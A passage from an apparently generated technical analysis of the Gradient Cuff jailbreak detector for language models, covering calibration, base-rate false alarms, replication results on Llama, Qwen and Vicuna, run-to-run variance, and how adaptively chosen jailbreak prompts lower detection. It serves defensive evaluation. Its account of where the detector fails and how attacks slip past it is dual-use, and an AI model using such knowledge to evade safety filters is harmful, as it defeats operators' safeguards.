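Changing the model can matter more. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2, yet the thresholds for the two models are 131 and 429. Even a new system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's text, can change how often a model refuses. Hu and colleagues tested one that reminds the model to be responsible. With that prompt and no detector, LLaMA-2 refused 13.4% of the benign test prompts, compared with 1.2% with the usual system prompt and the vote in place.

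Larsen's results suggest that raising the temperature also moves some refusal probabilities away from 0 and 1, which raises the noise floor. An operator therefore needs to recalibrate after any such change, and to check the share of flagged prompts regularly in case the traffic has shifted.

### Rare attacks and the value of a flag

Even a correctly calibrated detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is malicious and that the detector has its original Vicuna rates, a true positive rate of 0.743 and a false positive rate of 0.034. In a million prompts:

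- 100 are malicious, and the detector flags about 74 of them.
- 999,900 are benign, and it flags about 34,000 of them.

Only about 0.2% of the flags are correct. A flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is malicious by about 22 (0.743/0.034), but the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they rise only to about 1 to 458.

| Share of prompts that are malicious | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% |
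| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. Gradient Cuff refuses it. At a false positive rate of 3.4%, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts has about a 50% chance of having at least one refused, if the errors are independent. If the operator passes flagged prompts to a second, more accurate test, false alarms take extra computing time but needn't affect the user.

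If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 13,500 for half of the flags to be correct, even if the higher threshold didn't reduce detection. To set that threshold with even ten benign prompts above it, the operator would need to score about 135,000 benign prompts, which would take nearly 15 million responses at 110 per prompt. No threshold would work if more than one benign prompt in 13,500 reached the maximum score.

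### Later tests by other researchers

Three later studies ran Gradient Cuff as a baseline, with different models, prompts and measures of success:

| Study | Models | Benign prompts | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, Vicuna-7B | Chatbot Arena | Share of jailbreak prompts refused, by keyword |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Everyday instructions, sensitive but harmless requests | Share of attacks that produce a harmful answer |
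| *SelfGrader* | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Vicuna-13B | The same two kinds, plus mathematics and programming tasks | Share that produce a harmful answer, and share that pass the detector |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B | Everyday instructions, sensitive but harmless requests, real chats | How well the score ranks attacks above benign prompts |

Wang and colleagues surveyed guardrails in general, including SelfDefend, a detector that several of them had helped develop. Their attacks included automated ones such as GCG and TAP, 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, 315 harmful requests in many languages, and 600 conversations that approach a harmful request over several turns. On Llama-3-8B, Gradient Cuff lowered the average attack success rate from 0.237 to 0.148, a fall of 38%, and its delay was among the longest of the guardrails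 compared.

*SelfGrader* drew on the same prompt collections and also used Llama-3-8B, but Gradient Cuff did much better in its tests. Average attack success fell by 76%, from 9.98% to 2.39%, and only 7.67% of the jailbreak prompts passed the detector. One likely reason for the gap is that the main test in *SelfGrader* left out three automated attacks, all from the earlier survey's collection, that revise their prompts in response to the model's answers. These attacks can keep trying new prompts after a refusal, so they should be harder to stop.

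The price of the better detection was a very high rate of false alarms on Llama-3-8B:

| Benign prompts | Number of prompts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks (HumanEval) | 164 | 51.2% |
| Everyday instructions (AlpacaEval) | 805 | 24.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 150 | 15.3% |
| Sensitive but harmless requests (OR-Bench) | 1,000 | 10.0% |

The four false-alarm rates average 25.2%. At that rate, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by less than 4, compared with 22 in the original Vicuna experiment. The rate for everyday instructions was 24%, far higher than a threshold calibrated to 5% on similar prompts would have produced, so the threshold was probably calibrated on different prompts or a different model.

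Surprisingly, sensitive requests caused the fewest false alarms, and programming tasks, which have little to do with safety, caused the most. Perhaps the perturbation made the prompts hard for Llama-3 to interpret, and it responded with apologies for not understanding them. A radius of 0.02 may disturb Llama-3's embeddings more than those of the models Hu and colleagues used to choose it. Code would plausibly be affected most, since small details determine its meaning.

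### A detector that flagged nothing

*SelfGrader* also tested Gradient Cuff on two newer Qwen models:

| Model | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with Gradient Cuff | Jailbreak prompts that passed | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9% | 9.9% | 50.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |

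On Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the models, the detector let every prompt through. This gave it a false positive rate of zero, so a low false positive rate alone doesn't show that a detector works.

Qwen3.5-9B produced almost no harmful answers to these prompts, so it must have refused or deflected nearly all of them. The first step of Gradient Cuff should have rejected many of them by majority vote. Most likely, the sampled responses contained none of the phrases on the keyword list, either because the model words its refusals differently or because the refusal came after the part the detector checked. If the rule never detects a refusal, f(x) is always 1 and every score is zero. An operator can catch this failure by running a few plainly harmful requests through the detector after each model update.

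The results on Vicuna-13B are closer to the original ones. The detector flagged 92% of GCG prompts, compared with 89% on the smaller Vicuna. It was again weak on AutoDAN prompts, flagging only 22% of them, compared with 49% in the original experiment.

### Variation between runs

*SelfGrader* repeated the Llama-3-8B test with four random seeds. An average of 7.1% of the 1,000 internet jailbreaks got past the detector, with a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points between runs. For 315 requests in Bengali, the average was 16.1% and the standard deviation was 6.7 points.

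These variations are too large to come from independent errors. If chance decided each prompt's verdict separately, the share of the 1,000 prompts that passed would vary by at most about 0.8 points between runs, and the share of the 315 by about 2.1. Something in each run must have shifted many verdicts together. The perturbation directions could do this if the program draws ten vectors once and uses them for every prompt, as the repeated maximum scores in the original results suggest. Recalibrating the threshold in each run would have a similar effect.

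If the variation comes from the directions, testing more prompts with the same seed can't reveal it, because every prompt uses the same randomly drawn directions. An operator should therefore repeat the evaluation with several seeds. Changing the seed after calibration also invalidates the threshold, because the benign scores were computed with different directions.

Gradient Cuff took 39.76 seconds per prompt in this test, 46 times as long as the undefended model's 0.86 seconds. Hu and colleagues measured a factor of about 11. The difference probably comes mostly from batching. The detector needed only 1.8 GB of extra memory here, compared with about 16 GB in the original Vicuna measurements, which suggests that the program generated far fewer responses at a time. On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector took 80.70 seconds.

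### A fixed threshold of 100

The June 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues is the least favourable to Gradient Cuff. They tested ten attacks on four models and reported the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model | Average over ten attacks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.647 | 0.512 | 0.772 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.432 | 0.187 | 0.688 |
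| Mistral-7B | 0.600 | 0.340 | 0.820 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.668 | 0.430 | 0.907 |

Their own detector, which tracks how a prompt's internal representation changes from layer to layer, averaged 0.94. Gradient Cuff did better than SmoothLLM on three of the four models.

These areas under the ROC curve are below the minimum implied by the original results. A detector with true positive rate T and false positive rate F has an area of at least T(1 − F), because lowering the threshold never reduces the true positive rate. The rates from Hu and colleagues therefore imply areas of at least 0.86 on LLaMA-2 and 0.72 on Vicuna, although those rates also count the model's own final refusals as detections.

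The results from Zhang and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with one another. Their calibrated test detected 90% of GCG prompts at a 5% false positive rate, which implies an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.855. In the comparison of ten attacks, the area for GCG on Llama-2 is 0.570. Some of the benign prompts in that comparison came from real chats, so both figures could be right, but only if those chats scored far higher than the everyday instructions.

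Zhang and colleagues may have left out Gradient Cuff's first step, the vote, which would explain much of the discrepancy. They describe the detector's decision as a comparison of the gradient norm with a threshold and don't mention the vote. If they ranked prompts by the norm alone, a jailbreak that the model refused every time, before and after perturbation, would score zero, just like a harmless prompt that the model always answered. The vote would have caught that jailbreak. On a model that firmly refuses many jailbreaks, the norm alone could then rank attacks below benign prompts, as happened on Llama-3. *SelfGrader* reports that 92% of jailbreaks failed to get past the detector on the same model.

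Zhang and colleagues also give a fixed threshold of 100 in describing their set-up, but state elsewhere that they calibrated every detector to 5% false positives. This inconsistency can't explain the low areas under the ROC curve, which don't depend on the threshold. The threshold still matters to anyone who copies the setting, because 100 is just above the noise floor of 99 for a prompt that the model refuses one time in twenty.

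This threshold can flag a harmless prompt even when perturbing the prompt doesn't change its refusal rate. We calculate that the detector would flag such a prompt in about 4% of tests if the model refuses it 1% of the time, and in about 27% of tests if the model refuses it 5% of the time. As shown earlier, a single refusal among the ten original responses can be enough to trigger a flag.

Zhang and colleagues report a spread of 0.000 over three runs for Gradient Cuff. The detector samples 110 random responses, so its results can't be that stable unless every run uses the same seed, which the published code fixes by default. The zeros therefore don't measure sampling noise, which *SelfGrader* found to be large across four seeds.

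*SelfGrader* and Zhang and colleagues both proposed their own detectors, and researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method. Their figures are therefore better evidence of how Gradient Cuff performs on a new model with little adjustment than of what it could achieve after careful calibration. They may be more relevant to an operator who plans to install the published code without changing the settings.

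### Prompts chosen to pass the detector

Prompts chosen with knowledge of the detector can lower its detection rate. In the worst case that Hu and colleagues tested, the rate fell from 0.694 to 0.356. Calibration does not prevent this. The operator can estimate the false alarm rate by sampling benign prompts, but attackers decide which malicious prompts to send, so a detection rate measured on one set of attacks may not hold for the next.

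Statistical error bounds apply to a prompt fixed before the test, so they don't solve the problem either. Suppose a bound guarantees that a jailbreak with a high true score gets a low measured score at most 5% of the time. If 20 such jailbreaks are each at that 5% limit and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a low score is about 64%. For a bound to cover the lowest-scoring of m prompts, the allowed error probability for each one has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m.

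Ten directions can't meet that requirement for large m. If the model always answers a jailbreak, but half of all directions make it refuse every time, ten random directions have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all missing those refusals. Among 1,000 such prompts, each tested with fresh directions, the chance that at least one scores zero is about 62%. Sampling more responses per direction wouldn't change this figure, but using 20 directions would lower it to about 0.1%.

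Testing more directions helps only when a jailbreak scores low by chance. Some jailbreaks keep working under nearly every perturbation of this size, so their true scores are low, and a more precise estimate would still fall below the threshold.
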